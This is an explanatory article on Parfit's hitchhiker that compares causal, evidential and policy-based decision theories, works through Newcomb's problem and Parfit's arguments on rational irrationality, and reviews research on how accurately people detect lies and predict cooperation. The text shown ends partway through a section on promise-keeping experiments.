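# Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless decision theory: when a rational agent can commit itself to pay

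## What a commitment problem is, and the two standard theories of choice

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A traveller has broken down in a desert, and the only driver for miles will offer a lift to town if and only if the driver expects the traveller to pay on arrival. The driver is good at reading people. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain from the driver, so paying is a pure loss. The driver can tell that a traveller who always does what is best for them at the time will not pay, and so leaves them in the desert.

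The philosopher Derek Parfit published the case in 1984. Some philosophers think the traveller's fate counts against the theory of rationality the traveller follows. Others think the traveller reasons correctly but is in a situation where correct reasoning leads to a bad outcome. Readers need a little game theory and the two standard theories of rational choice to follow this dispute.

### Two farmers and a harvest

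David Hume described this kind of problem in the eighteenth century, long before Parfit. In *Of the obligation of promises*, he imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other. If I help you harvest today, you will have no reason to help me tomorrow, because your corn will already be in. I foresee this and leave you to work alone. You do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests.

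Hume explains that the two farmers' favours cannot happen at the same time, so one farmer must help first and then depend on the other's gratitude. The problem arises even though neither has lied or misunderstood anything. The farmer whose corn ripens first would gain this morning from being bound to work tomorrow. A commitment problem is a situation like this, in which an agent would gain now from being bound to a later act that it will then have no reason to perform.

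The traveller in the desert has the same problem. Preston Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) makes the two choices identical by assigning the same dollar values to both stories. In each, the later act (paying the driver, or returning a day's work) costs $1,000, and the earlier benefit (the rescue, or the saved harvest) is worth $1,000,000.

### Reasoning from the end

Game theorists analyse such cases by backward induction, which means solving the last choice first and working back. Suppose the detour costs the driver $100 in fuel and time. The driver moves first and either helps or leaves. If the driver helps, the traveller then chooses whether to pay.

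| What happens | Driver gets | Traveller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Driver helps, traveller pays | $900 | $999,000 |
| Driver helps, traveller does not pay | −$100 | $1,000,000 |

Once in town, the traveller would compare $999,000 from paying with $1,000,000 from not paying, and would keep the money. The driver knows this in the desert, so he or she expects to lose $100 by helping and nothing by leaving, and therefore leaves. Both end with zero, although a rescue followed by payment would have been worth $900 to the driver and $999,000 to the traveller.

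The argument assumes what game theorists call sequential rationality, which the lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* define as optimal behaviour from any point in the game onward. The traveller's plan has to be the best one in the desert, and what remains of it has to be the best one in town. "Pay on arrival" is the best plan in the desert, but paying is no longer the best choice once the traveller is in town.

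Removing the bottom row of the table, so that a rescued traveller has to pay, makes the traveller $999,000 better off. An extra option normally does no harm, since one can ignore it. The option of not paying does harm here because somebody else acts on a prediction of whether the traveller will take it.

The tree leaves out the driver's ability to predict whether this particular traveller will pay. The driver in the tree assumes that people do what is best for themselves, and so leaves behind even an unusual traveller who really would pay. Parfit's driver can recognise that traveller and takes them home. This driver is a predictor, which means anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

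### How people ordinarily bind themselves

Most commitment problems have a practical remedy. Hume's was the promise, which he argued both announces a resolution and, by its form of words, subjects the speaker to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they fail. This gives the speaker a new motive to keep their word.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied such remedies in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. They are all forms of precommitment, a step an agent takes in advance that makes a later act certain or leaves the agent worse off for failing to perform it. The simplest is the enforceable contract. Schelling points out that the right to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's privileges, is the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. When two parties move in turn, the second to move is the one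 who needs this power.

When no court will enforce a bargain, people have used hostages or relied on reputation. Reputation works when future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating once. If there are no future dealings, the parties can sometimes create them by dividing the bargain into pieces. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither ever has more than one small contribution at risk. This can still fail by backward induction. If both know which instalment is the last, no later instalment deters cheating on it, so nothing deters cheating on the one before, and so on back to the first. In practice, reputation works best when nobody is sure which dealing will be the last.

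A more drastic method is to destroy one's own options, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. A milder version is to make an option too expensive to use. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he can truthfully tell the seller that he will not go above $16,000. Schelling notes that the seller can defeat this device by paying the third party to release the buyer from the bet.

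A penalty must also exceed the gain from breaking one's word, which for our traveller is $1,000. A smaller penalty would be a loss that didn't change the later choice, so a sensible agent would not take it on.

Sometimes a commitment problem has no ready solution. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly bind himself to silence, and both may search desperately for a way to do it. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

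The hitchhiker case rules out all these remedies by stipulation, and Greene sets out the assumptions this requires. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping as much money as possible, not about keeping promises or rewarding helpers. Before the driver decides, the traveller cannot bind themselves or otherwise change the choice they will face in town. The driver cannot impose a cost of $1,000 or more on a traveller who refuses to pay. A contract, a valuable hostage or a reputation worth protecting would violate these conditions.

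Excluding commitment devices can look like cheating, since real travellers have wallets, phones and consciences. Greene answers that a traveller who can take a drug that forces them to pay faces a different and easy decision problem, because under any theory they should take it. Without such devices, the remaining question is whether an agent's way of choosing could do what a contract usually does.

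### Expected utility, acts and policies

Under both standard theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The probabilities used to evaluate an act must take that act into account. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she would have had more fun without studying. She concludes that she should not study, but she has ignored the effect of studying on her chances. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. The expected utility of studying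 is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

This kind of calculation can be applied to an act or to a policy. An act is a single choice at a single moment, such as handing over $1,000 in town. A policy specifies what the agent does for each observation it might make. The traveller may observe "I have been left behind" or "I have arrived in town", but has a choice to make only in the second case, so there are two policies: pay on arrival, or do not. Once the traveller is in town, the act of keeping the money is better by $1,000. But when the policies are compared from the desert, paying is far better if the driver can tell which policy the traveller has. The standard theories evaluate acts at the time of action, whereas updateless decision theory evaluates policies.

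### Two readings of "if"

The student's calculation used the probability of passing *if* she studies. Decision theorists are divided between two interpretations of that "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability: how likely is a state of the world, given the information that the agent performs the act? It tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) asks how likely it is that the state *would* obtain if the agent *were* to perform the act. It tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In symbols, with A for an act, S for a state, U for utility and the sum running over all the states:

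EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, and A > S stands for "if A were done, S would obtain". The second formula goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it as one of several formulas that agree in ordinary cases.

The two readings give the same answer for the student, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps cause it. They give different answers when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss has no influence on the second.

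### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the version given here. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice and left. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

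| | Million in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, and the expected utility (counting a dollar as one unit) is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the agent takes one box. With these sums of money, the agent would take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

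An agent who follows CDT notes that the money is already in box B or it is not, and that nothing the agent does now can change the probability *p* that it is there. Box B alone is therefore worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both and usually finds box B empty.

The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reject this argument. The textbook compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because of where they sit. It also imagines a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in box B. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people,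 and a rational person who leaves with $1,000 only ever had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

EDT has a problem too. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so on the usual formulation an agent who follows EDT gives it up, which looks like a pointless sacrifice. Refined versions of EDT let the agent smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows these versions also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

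They then ask whether an agent who follows CDT would accept an offer, before the predictor makes her forecast, that binds the agent to take only box B. The agent certainly would, since being bound at that stage *causes* the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would refuse to be bound not to smoke, because that would not affect whether they have the lesion. Newcomb's problem is therefore a commitment problem by the agent's own reasoning, because they would gain from being bound in advance to a choice that they will have no reason to make when the time comes. Defenders of CDT can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is itself irrational.

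Greene argues that the hitchhiker also faces a Newcomb problem, in which the driver is the predictor, the rescue is the million and the payment is the thousand. But unlike the agent in front of box B, the traveller in town already knows the prediction, because the driver would not have stopped without predicting payment. The case is therefore like a Newcomb problem in which box B is opened before the agent chooses.

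## Parfit's original case: a promise made by someone who cannot lie

Greene compared the hitchhiker with Newcomb's problem nearly thirty years after the case first appeared in print. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) was instead asking whether a theory of rationality is mistaken if people who follow it do worse than people who don't.

Parfit was testing the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible for them. It implies that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. Under uncertainty, it recommends the act with the greatest expected benefit to you, counting only benefits that the act might *produce*, so it is in effect a selfish version of CDT.

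Parfit calls a person who never does what they believe will be worse for them "never self-denying". "Selfish" would be the wrong word, because such a person may love their friends and help them out of love, as long as they don't expect to be worse off for it.

Parfit first uses the example of Kate to show that it could be bad for a person to be like this. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then writing would bore her and she would be even less happy than she is now. It is therefore better for Kate to have a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own happiness. This example assumes that her life goes better when she is happier. A reader who thinks a life goes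 well when people get what they want can reply that Kate gains from overworking, because her books are better for it. The hitchhiker example addresses that objection.

### A night in the desert

In Parfit's story, a traveller stranded in the desert at midnight flags down a stranger and offers a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The traveller is never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for them, so they know they would break the promise once home. The stranger knows this too, because the traveller cannot lie convincingly and is always given away by a blush or a tone of voice. The stranger therefore refuses, and the traveller spends the night in the desert. A trustworthy person, disposed to keep promises even at a loss, would have got the lift.

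Nobody dies in this story, but later versions are harsher. In LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry on a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny facial movements, and the price is $100 from a cash machine. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, from an online reference site, uses the same sums as Greene. Even when discussing the original case, Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes a traveller who may be left to die.

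What the driver can detect matters more than the higher stakes, which do not change the reasoning. Parfit's stranger detects lies, and so learns whether the traveller believes their own promise. Greene objects that this belief is only evidence of what the driver wants to know, which is whether the traveller will pay. A driver would leave a sincere traveller behind if they expected a change of heart in town, and would rescue an insincere one they expected to relent. On this view, being transparent means being reliably predictable. Greene illustrates this with a 90% chance of rescue for a traveller who would pay and a 10% chance for one who would not. In the original story, detecting lies also reveals whether the traveller will pay, because the traveller knows perfectly well what they will do.

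### Why the traveller cannot simply decide to pay

An obvious objection is that a traveller who always does what is best for themselves would decide to keep the promise, because that decision would get them home.

Parfit replies that the traveller cannot decide to pay. The traveller is never self-denying, so they know that they will not pay, and, as Parfit puts it, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If they can decide to pay, they must believe that they will have stopped being never self-denying when the time comes. Parfit also assumes that they would believe this only if it were true. A traveller who decides to pay is therefore someone who will accept a loss to keep a promise, which Parfit has argued is the better kind of person to be in the desert.

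Without the added assumption, a traveller who thought too well of their own character could promise sincerely, pass any test for lying, and then discover in town that they would rather keep the money. That traveller would lose nothing by being never self-denying. So the argument needs either a traveller who cannot be wrong about themselves or a driver who can tell what the traveller will actually do, whatever the traveller believes.

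### Good advice that leads to an irrational act

It seems to follow that the Self-interest Theory is bad for the people who follow it. Parfit calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Sometimes the cause is incompetence, as with a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it but keeps getting caught. The traveller's case is different because each of their acts is the best one available. They lose out because of their disposition, the settled tendency to choose in a certain way, which the stranger can detect.

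He nevertheless denies that the theory fails by its own standards. Suppose the traveller could become trustworthy before the journey. People change their dispositions by, for instance, forming habits, changing their work or having children. On Greene's figures, becoming trustworthy would leave the traveller $999,000 better off than staying in the desert, so the Self-interest Theory recommends it. Once the traveller is in town, the same theory implies that paying is irrational, because keeping the $1,000 would be better for the traveller. These verdicts are consistent because the first is about acquiring a disposition and the second is about an act the disposition leads to. Chappell illustrates the first with an imagined pill that would make the traveller always keep promises. An egoist would take it, even though it would end their egoism.

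The theory also ranks being never self-denying as the supremely rational disposition, so it may look as if the traveller should both have this disposition and get rid of it. Parfit answers by distinguishing two kinds of aim. Every theory of rationality gives people the formal aim of acting rationally, but theories differ in their substantive aims. The only substantive aim here is that one's life go well, so having the most rational disposition matters only if it helps with that. A traveller who could have changed and did not is like a patient who ignores a doctor's good advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies. The comparison does not cover a traveller who is unable to change, since that traveller has ignored no advice, and Parfit treats that case separately.

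Parfit concedes that it would be more profitable to *seem* trustworthy, and cheat when it was safe, than to be trustworthy. He assumes complete transparency to give his opponents their best case. He adds that many people really are poor liars, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors could expose everyone else's lies too.

The theory implies that the traveller will act irrationally at some point, whatever they do. They are irrational in failing to change if they remain never self-denying, and irrational in paying if they do change. Critics may object that nobody can be required to do the impossible. Parfit answers them with a story about a robbery.

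### The robber and the drug

Parfit calls this case Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist's work on how irrationality can be useful in conflict. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to get there. The robber orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting the children, one by one, unless he has it in five minutes. Giving him the gold is dangerous because he may kill the family to stop them from describing him or his car. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous because he may kill a child to show that he is serious.

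The owner takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling around the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats are useless against him in this state, and he is unlikely to write down the robber's number plate, so the robber's best course is to run.

The owner was rational to take the drug on any plausible theory, but what he does under its influence is crazy. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The case shows that a sensible theory can recommend making yourself act irrationally, and can leave you with no fully rational course of action. Parfit uses it to reject a principle he labels G1. According to G1, if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to rid yourself of it, then it cannot be irrational to act on that motive. While the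 robber is in the house, the owner's madness meets both conditions, yet his acts are irrational.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the story to answer a possible objection, that the ravings are rational because they help convince the robber. The robber now sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. When the owner burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, this achieves nothing, but he is still safer being in the state that makes him do it.

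The example is effective against G1, but a trustworthy traveller has little in common with a drugged man, since someone who keeps agreements to their own disadvantage is following a principle. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, points out that the owner's acts follow no recognisable principle of conduct. One can agree that the owner's ravings are irrational and still think that choices made on a good principle inherit the principle's rationality.

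G1 would be of little help to the traveller even if it were true, because its second condition is that losing the motive would be irrational. In town, with the lift over and no reputation to protect, the traveller would gain $1,000 by ceasing to be trustworthy for a few minutes. Parfit says the same about agreements in general. Trustworthiness serves our interests while we are negotiating, but may no longer do so when we have to keep our side of the agreement.

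### Would a useful belief be true?

Perhaps the traveller cannot become trustworthy while believing that it is irrational to keep a costly promise. They would then have to change their mind about what is rational, which is hard to do for the sake of a reward. Parfit suggests hiring hypnotists to change the belief and erase the memory of the visit. The memory would have to go for the same reason that a dying man who paid to believe himself healthy could not keep believing it if he remembered the payment.

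If this can be done, the Self-interest Theory recommends acquiring the belief that it is rational to keep promises even at a loss. Some philosophers have thought that this recommendation supports the belief. Among them was David Gauthier, who held that acts are rational when they come from a disposition worth having. If these philosophers are right, we can show on grounds of self-interest that it can be rational to act morally when morality and self-interest conflict.

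Parfit has a short argument against them, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The new belief contradicts the Self-interest Theory, so if the theory is true, the belief must be false. If the theory is false, its recommendations are no evidence for anything, so the belief gets no support in either case. Resisting this argument requires the principle he calls G3, on which a belief gains support when a false theory of rationality implies that we should adopt it. But a false theory might imply that we should believe the Earth is flat, and this would not support that belief.

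Opponents might instead rely on G2, the more tempting claim that if it is rational to make yourself believe that some way of acting is rational, then it *is* rational to act in that way. Parfit argues against G2 with a two-part story involving two new types of character. A threat-fulfiller always carries out their threats, even when doing so is worse for both them and the victim. A threat-ignorer never gives in to threats, whatever the cost.

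In the first part, My Slavery, two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could destroy the island. By threatening to explode it, this person forces the other to work as a slave. Killing the master would be no use, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. The slave's way out is to become a threat-ignorer, and to be seen to have become one. There is then no point in threatening. If the slave can only manage this by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, it is rational to acquire that belief. (The same reasoning applies to promises, and an appendix to the book considers which dispositions would suit transparent people in general.)

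In the second part, How I End My Slavery, the former slave has become a threat-ignorer and is free. The former master momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave knows that the threat is real but refuses to hand over the coconut, and both die. It was rational to acquire the belief behind this refusal, but refusing was disastrous for the former slave and good for nobody. Parfit concludes that refusing was irrational, which would make G2 false.

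The later essay explains what goes wrong in G2. A reason for having a belief can bear either on whether the belief is true or on whether having it would benefit the believer. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if its agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would make this belief worth having, but the belief would still be false.

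### Theories that recommend their own replacement

If everyone were transparent, the Self-interest Theory might imply that we should all stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing, and insists that this is different from being self-defeating. People who stopped believing the theory would be better off, which is the aim it gives them, and it could still be true even if nobody believed it. Parfit admits that it would be natural to hope for a less convoluted theory, but sees no reason to assume that the true one is simpler.

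Chappell defends the same conclusion for moral theories with an argument that does not involve lie detectors. Any sane moral theory requires us to avoid disaster when the stakes are high. An evil demon could threaten a disaster unless we gave up the theory, so any sane moral theory could turn out to be self-effacing. Yet one of these theories must be correct. Whether a moral theory is correct does not depend on which demons exist, so actually being self-effacing counts against a theory no more than possibly being self-effacing does.

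This seems right, and a similar argument should work for theories of rationality. But showing that a self-effacing theory can be true only removes an objection to the Self-interest Theory. It gives us no reason to think that the theory is true, or that it is right about the traveller's payment.

### When the prediction was correct

The coconut story is the main evidence against G2, but it differs from the hitchhiker case in an important way. Being a threat-ignorer is useful because it prevents threats. The threat-ignorer only has to refuse the coconut because the other person's memory failed, so the disposition did not prevent the threat, and acting on it gets them killed. Trustworthiness helps the traveller by getting them home. By the time they have to hand over the money, the driver has judged them correctly and the disposition has worked. Even after paying, they are $999,000 better off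 than a traveller nobody would pick up.

A defender of paying could therefore give up G2 and look for a narrower principle. In an endnote, Parfit considers whether an act is rational if the Self-interest Theory recommends believing, *at the time of acting*, that it is rational. This handles the coconut case, because the theory recommended believing that it is rational to ignore threats only while the belief was useful, and recommends dropping it once the fatal threat has been made. But Parfit replies that the principle doesn't help with promises. When a promise falls due and keeping it would be a loss, the theory recommends dropping the belief in keeping promises as well. He is right about the traveller, who would now only lose $1,000 by keeping that belief.

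Another proposal is that an act is rational if it came from a disposition that the agent still has good reason to think they were better off for acquiring, taking its whole history into account. The traveller in town passes this test easily. The threat-ignorer in the original story fails it, because their disposition is about to get them killed. Parfit responds by changing the story. In the new version, the disposition to ignore threats once saved this person's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving up the coconut would soon lead to freedom. The disposition has been worth having, but acting on it would still be mad. Parfit concedes that staying true to a commitment "has some appeal" for promises, but finds hardly any sense in it for threats.

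The rewritten story is a good objection to judging acts by the lifetime record of a disposition, but it leaves out a feature of the hitchhiker case. The traveller's lift depended on the driver's forecast of this particular payment. The threat-ignorer benefited on an earlier occasion, and not because anyone foresaw the refusal of this particular coconut. If the driver never makes mistakes, no traveller reaches town and keeps the money. A story in which the prediction fails, or in which nobody made one, cannot show that this connection between the payment and the lift is irrelevant.

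Parfit would say that the rescue is irrelevant to whether the traveller should pay, because the payment does not bring it about. He argues that a good policy needs only the right intention or disposition, and that the costly acts which follow are "unwelcome side-effects". He is right about the causes, since the lift is over before any money changes hands. But if, as Greene argues, blushes and intentions matter only as signs of what the traveller will do, it is harder to accept that the payment was a side-effect of what the driver was responding to. Calling it a side-effect assumes that only an act's causal consequences count in its favour, which is the assumption that divides CDT from its rivals.

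Kagan's argument also leaves the question open, because it refutes only those who start from the Self-interest Theory and use its recommendations to argue for a rival theory. Darwall notes that one can instead start with an account of what a fully rational person would be like, and then count an act as rational if it follows from the principles that would guide such a person's choices. This argument does not assume the Self-interest Theory, so it does not depend on whether that theory is true. Parfit himself allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a costly promise.

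But Darwall also finds a weakness in this approach. If a person's principles are rational because having them serves that person's interests, it is hard to see why their acts should not be judged the same way. Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying leaves them $1,000 worse off. Anyone who calls the payment rational has to explain why a person should choose a disposition based on their interests but then act on it even when doing so goes against those interests.

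## A driver who detects lies 99 times in 100: why CDT and EDT do not pay

Parfit used the hitchhiker to ask whether the Self-interest Theory is mistaken. More recent writers use the case to compare CDT and EDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky made Paul Ekman the driver and assumed he was as selfish as the traveller, so the $100 fare is his only reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares later raised the fare to $1,000, set the loss from dying in the desert at $1,000,000, and had the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

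This driver sometimes makes mistakes, so a few travellers who will not pay still reach town. We can also use the error rate to calculate how accurate the driver must be before it is worth being someone who pays.

### What it is worth to be a payer

Suppose the 99% applies both ways, so that the driver is right about 99 of every 100 travellers who would pay and 99 of every 100 who would not. Count a free ride to town as zero. A traveller who would pay can then expect

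0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

and a traveller who would refuse can expect

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Most of the payer's expected loss comes from the 1% chance that the driver mistakes an honest traveller for a liar.

Being a payer would still be better if the driver were far less accurate. If the driver's accuracy is *p*, the payer expects −1,000*p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*) and the refuser expects −1,000,000*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The break-even point in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because an agent who takes one box gives up the $1,000 even when that box is empty, whereas a payer left in the desert does not pay the fare.

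The comparison can be made general. Let *h* be the chance that the driver rescues a traveller who would pay, *f* the chance that the driver rescues one who would refuse, *V* the value of a rescue and *c* the price. Measured from death in the desert, the payer's expected gain is *h*(*V* − *c*) and the refuser's is *fV*. It is therefore better to be a payer when

(*h* − *f*)*V* > *hc*.

The left side is the value of the extra chance of rescue that a payer gets, and the right side is the payer's expected payment. If a driver rescues everybody, or decides by tossing a coin, *h* equals *f* and being a payer only loses money. But when a life is worth a thousand times the fare, a very small difference between *h* and *f* is enough to make being a payer worthwhile.

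### The same choice, seen from town

These figures make no difference to a traveller who follows CDT and has reached town. Paying would cause a loss of $1,000 and could not cause the lift, which is already over. The state "the driver rescued me" therefore has probability 1 whether the traveller pays or refuses, and refusing is better by $1,000. This calculation does not use the driver's accuracy, so a more accurate driver would not change the result.

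In the desert, the traveller can predict this reasoning, so a promise to pay would be a lie. The lie is still worth telling because it has a 1% chance of success, but the traveller still has the refuser's expected loss of $990,000. In Arbital's version, the driver also checks for self-deception by asking whether the traveller is trying to think one thing now while knowing that they will probably think something else in the city.

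An agent who follows EDT also refuses to pay, even though they take one box in Newcomb's problem. They take one box because doing so is good news about what the predictor has done. Paying the driver would likewise be good news about the rescue if the traveller did not already know about it. But EDT evaluates an act using everything the agent has observed, and a traveller in town has observed that they are in town. Given that observation, the probability of rescue is 1 whether they pay or refuse, so paying only makes them $1,000 poorer.

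| Point of view | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Policies compared in the desert | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| CDT, in town | −$1,000 | $0 |
| EDT, in town | −$1,000 | $0 |

A small change to the story shows that the two theories refuse for different reasons. Suppose the traveller faints after the driver has decided, and wakes in a dark room that might be in town or might be a hut in the desert where they will soon die. Before finding out, they must decide whether to sign a payment order that takes effect only in town. A traveller who follows EDT signs, because signing is strong evidence that they are in town. A traveller who follows CDT refuses because, however likely they think it is that they are in town, signing cannot change where they are, and it costs them $1,000 if they are in town. When the lights come on and the follower of EDT sees the town outside, they wish they had not signed.

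If CDT is wrong here, it is because it ignores the connection between the payment and the forecast. EDT takes account of that connection until an observation makes it useless as evidence. Updateless and functional decision theory each change how the agent handles such observations, and both recommend paying.

An infallible driver would create a technical difficulty for EDT. No traveller could reach town and then refuse to pay, and probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula compares only acts with nonzero probability, so the traveller would pay because paying would be the only option left. With a 1% error rate, refusing in town is possible and EDT recommends it.

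### How well people read one another

If an accuracy of 50.03% is enough, a real driver might be accurate enough. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

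Suppose a driver had this level of skill and rescued everyone who seemed truthful. Then *h* would be 0.61 and *f* would be 0.53, since the driver would miss 53% of lies. The payer would expect to lose $390,610 and the refuser $470,000, so being a payer would be worth about $79,000 even with this mediocre driver. At these rates, being a payer is better only if the rescue is worth more than about 7.6 times its price, so a traveller offered a $50 benefit for $10 would do better as a refuser. This is only an illustration, because judging whether a statement is a lie is not the same task as judging whether a stranger will pay.

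There is little reason to think an expert would come close to 99%. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) reviews several decades of work and concludes that nobody has found a reliable non-verbal cue to lying. It also finds no scientific support for Ekman's hypothesis that tiny facial movements reveal lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than novices, with both groups averaging between 53% and 55%.

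Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan maintained that a minority of people have a real gift for detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes their disagreement with Bond and DePaulo, who reanalysed 142 laboratory studies. A judge who scores nine out of ten on a short test may just have been lucky, so they used a method that corrects for such errors. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports that Bond and DePaulo estimated the internal consistency of judges' scores at only 0.13, where 1 would mean that the tests measured a completely stable ability. This makes it unlikely that many people are much better judges than the rest.

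Greene objected to Parfit that a driver needs to know what the traveller will do, not whether the traveller is sincere. Some experiments have tested predictions of this kind using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes before playing. Everyone knew that the game was coming, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to appear cooperative. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

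Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies of this kind, reported in *We can see inside*. The first found no sign of accuracy, but the other two found some. When they pooled these with the three earlier studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who later cooperated as for those who later defected. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3.6, and results varied a good deal between studies.

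How much this would help a hitchhiker who pays depends on how trusting the driver is. If a driver would trust 60% of refusers, odds 2.2 times as high imply trusting about 77% of payers. Being a payer would then be better whenever a rescue was worth more than about 4.6 times its price. This is somewhat better for payers than the lie-detection figures suggest, but these players had up to half an hour to talk.

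At least one experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, players could choose their partners, which makes their position more like the driver's. They more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. If drivers behaved like that, *f* would be higher than *h* and an honest traveller would be worse off even if the ride were free.

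### Why people keep promises that cost them money

The evidence about promises is more encouraging than the evidence about faces. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game that closely resembles the hitchhiker's problem. The first player, in the driver's position, can stay out, which gives both players $5, or trust the second player. The second player can then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays the first player $12 unless it comes up 1. A selfish second player never rolls, so the first player should stay out.

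In some sessions the second player could first send a written message. Cooperation was much more common when the second player promised to roll, although standard game theory implies that the messages should have had no effect, since they were not binding and the players were anonymous.

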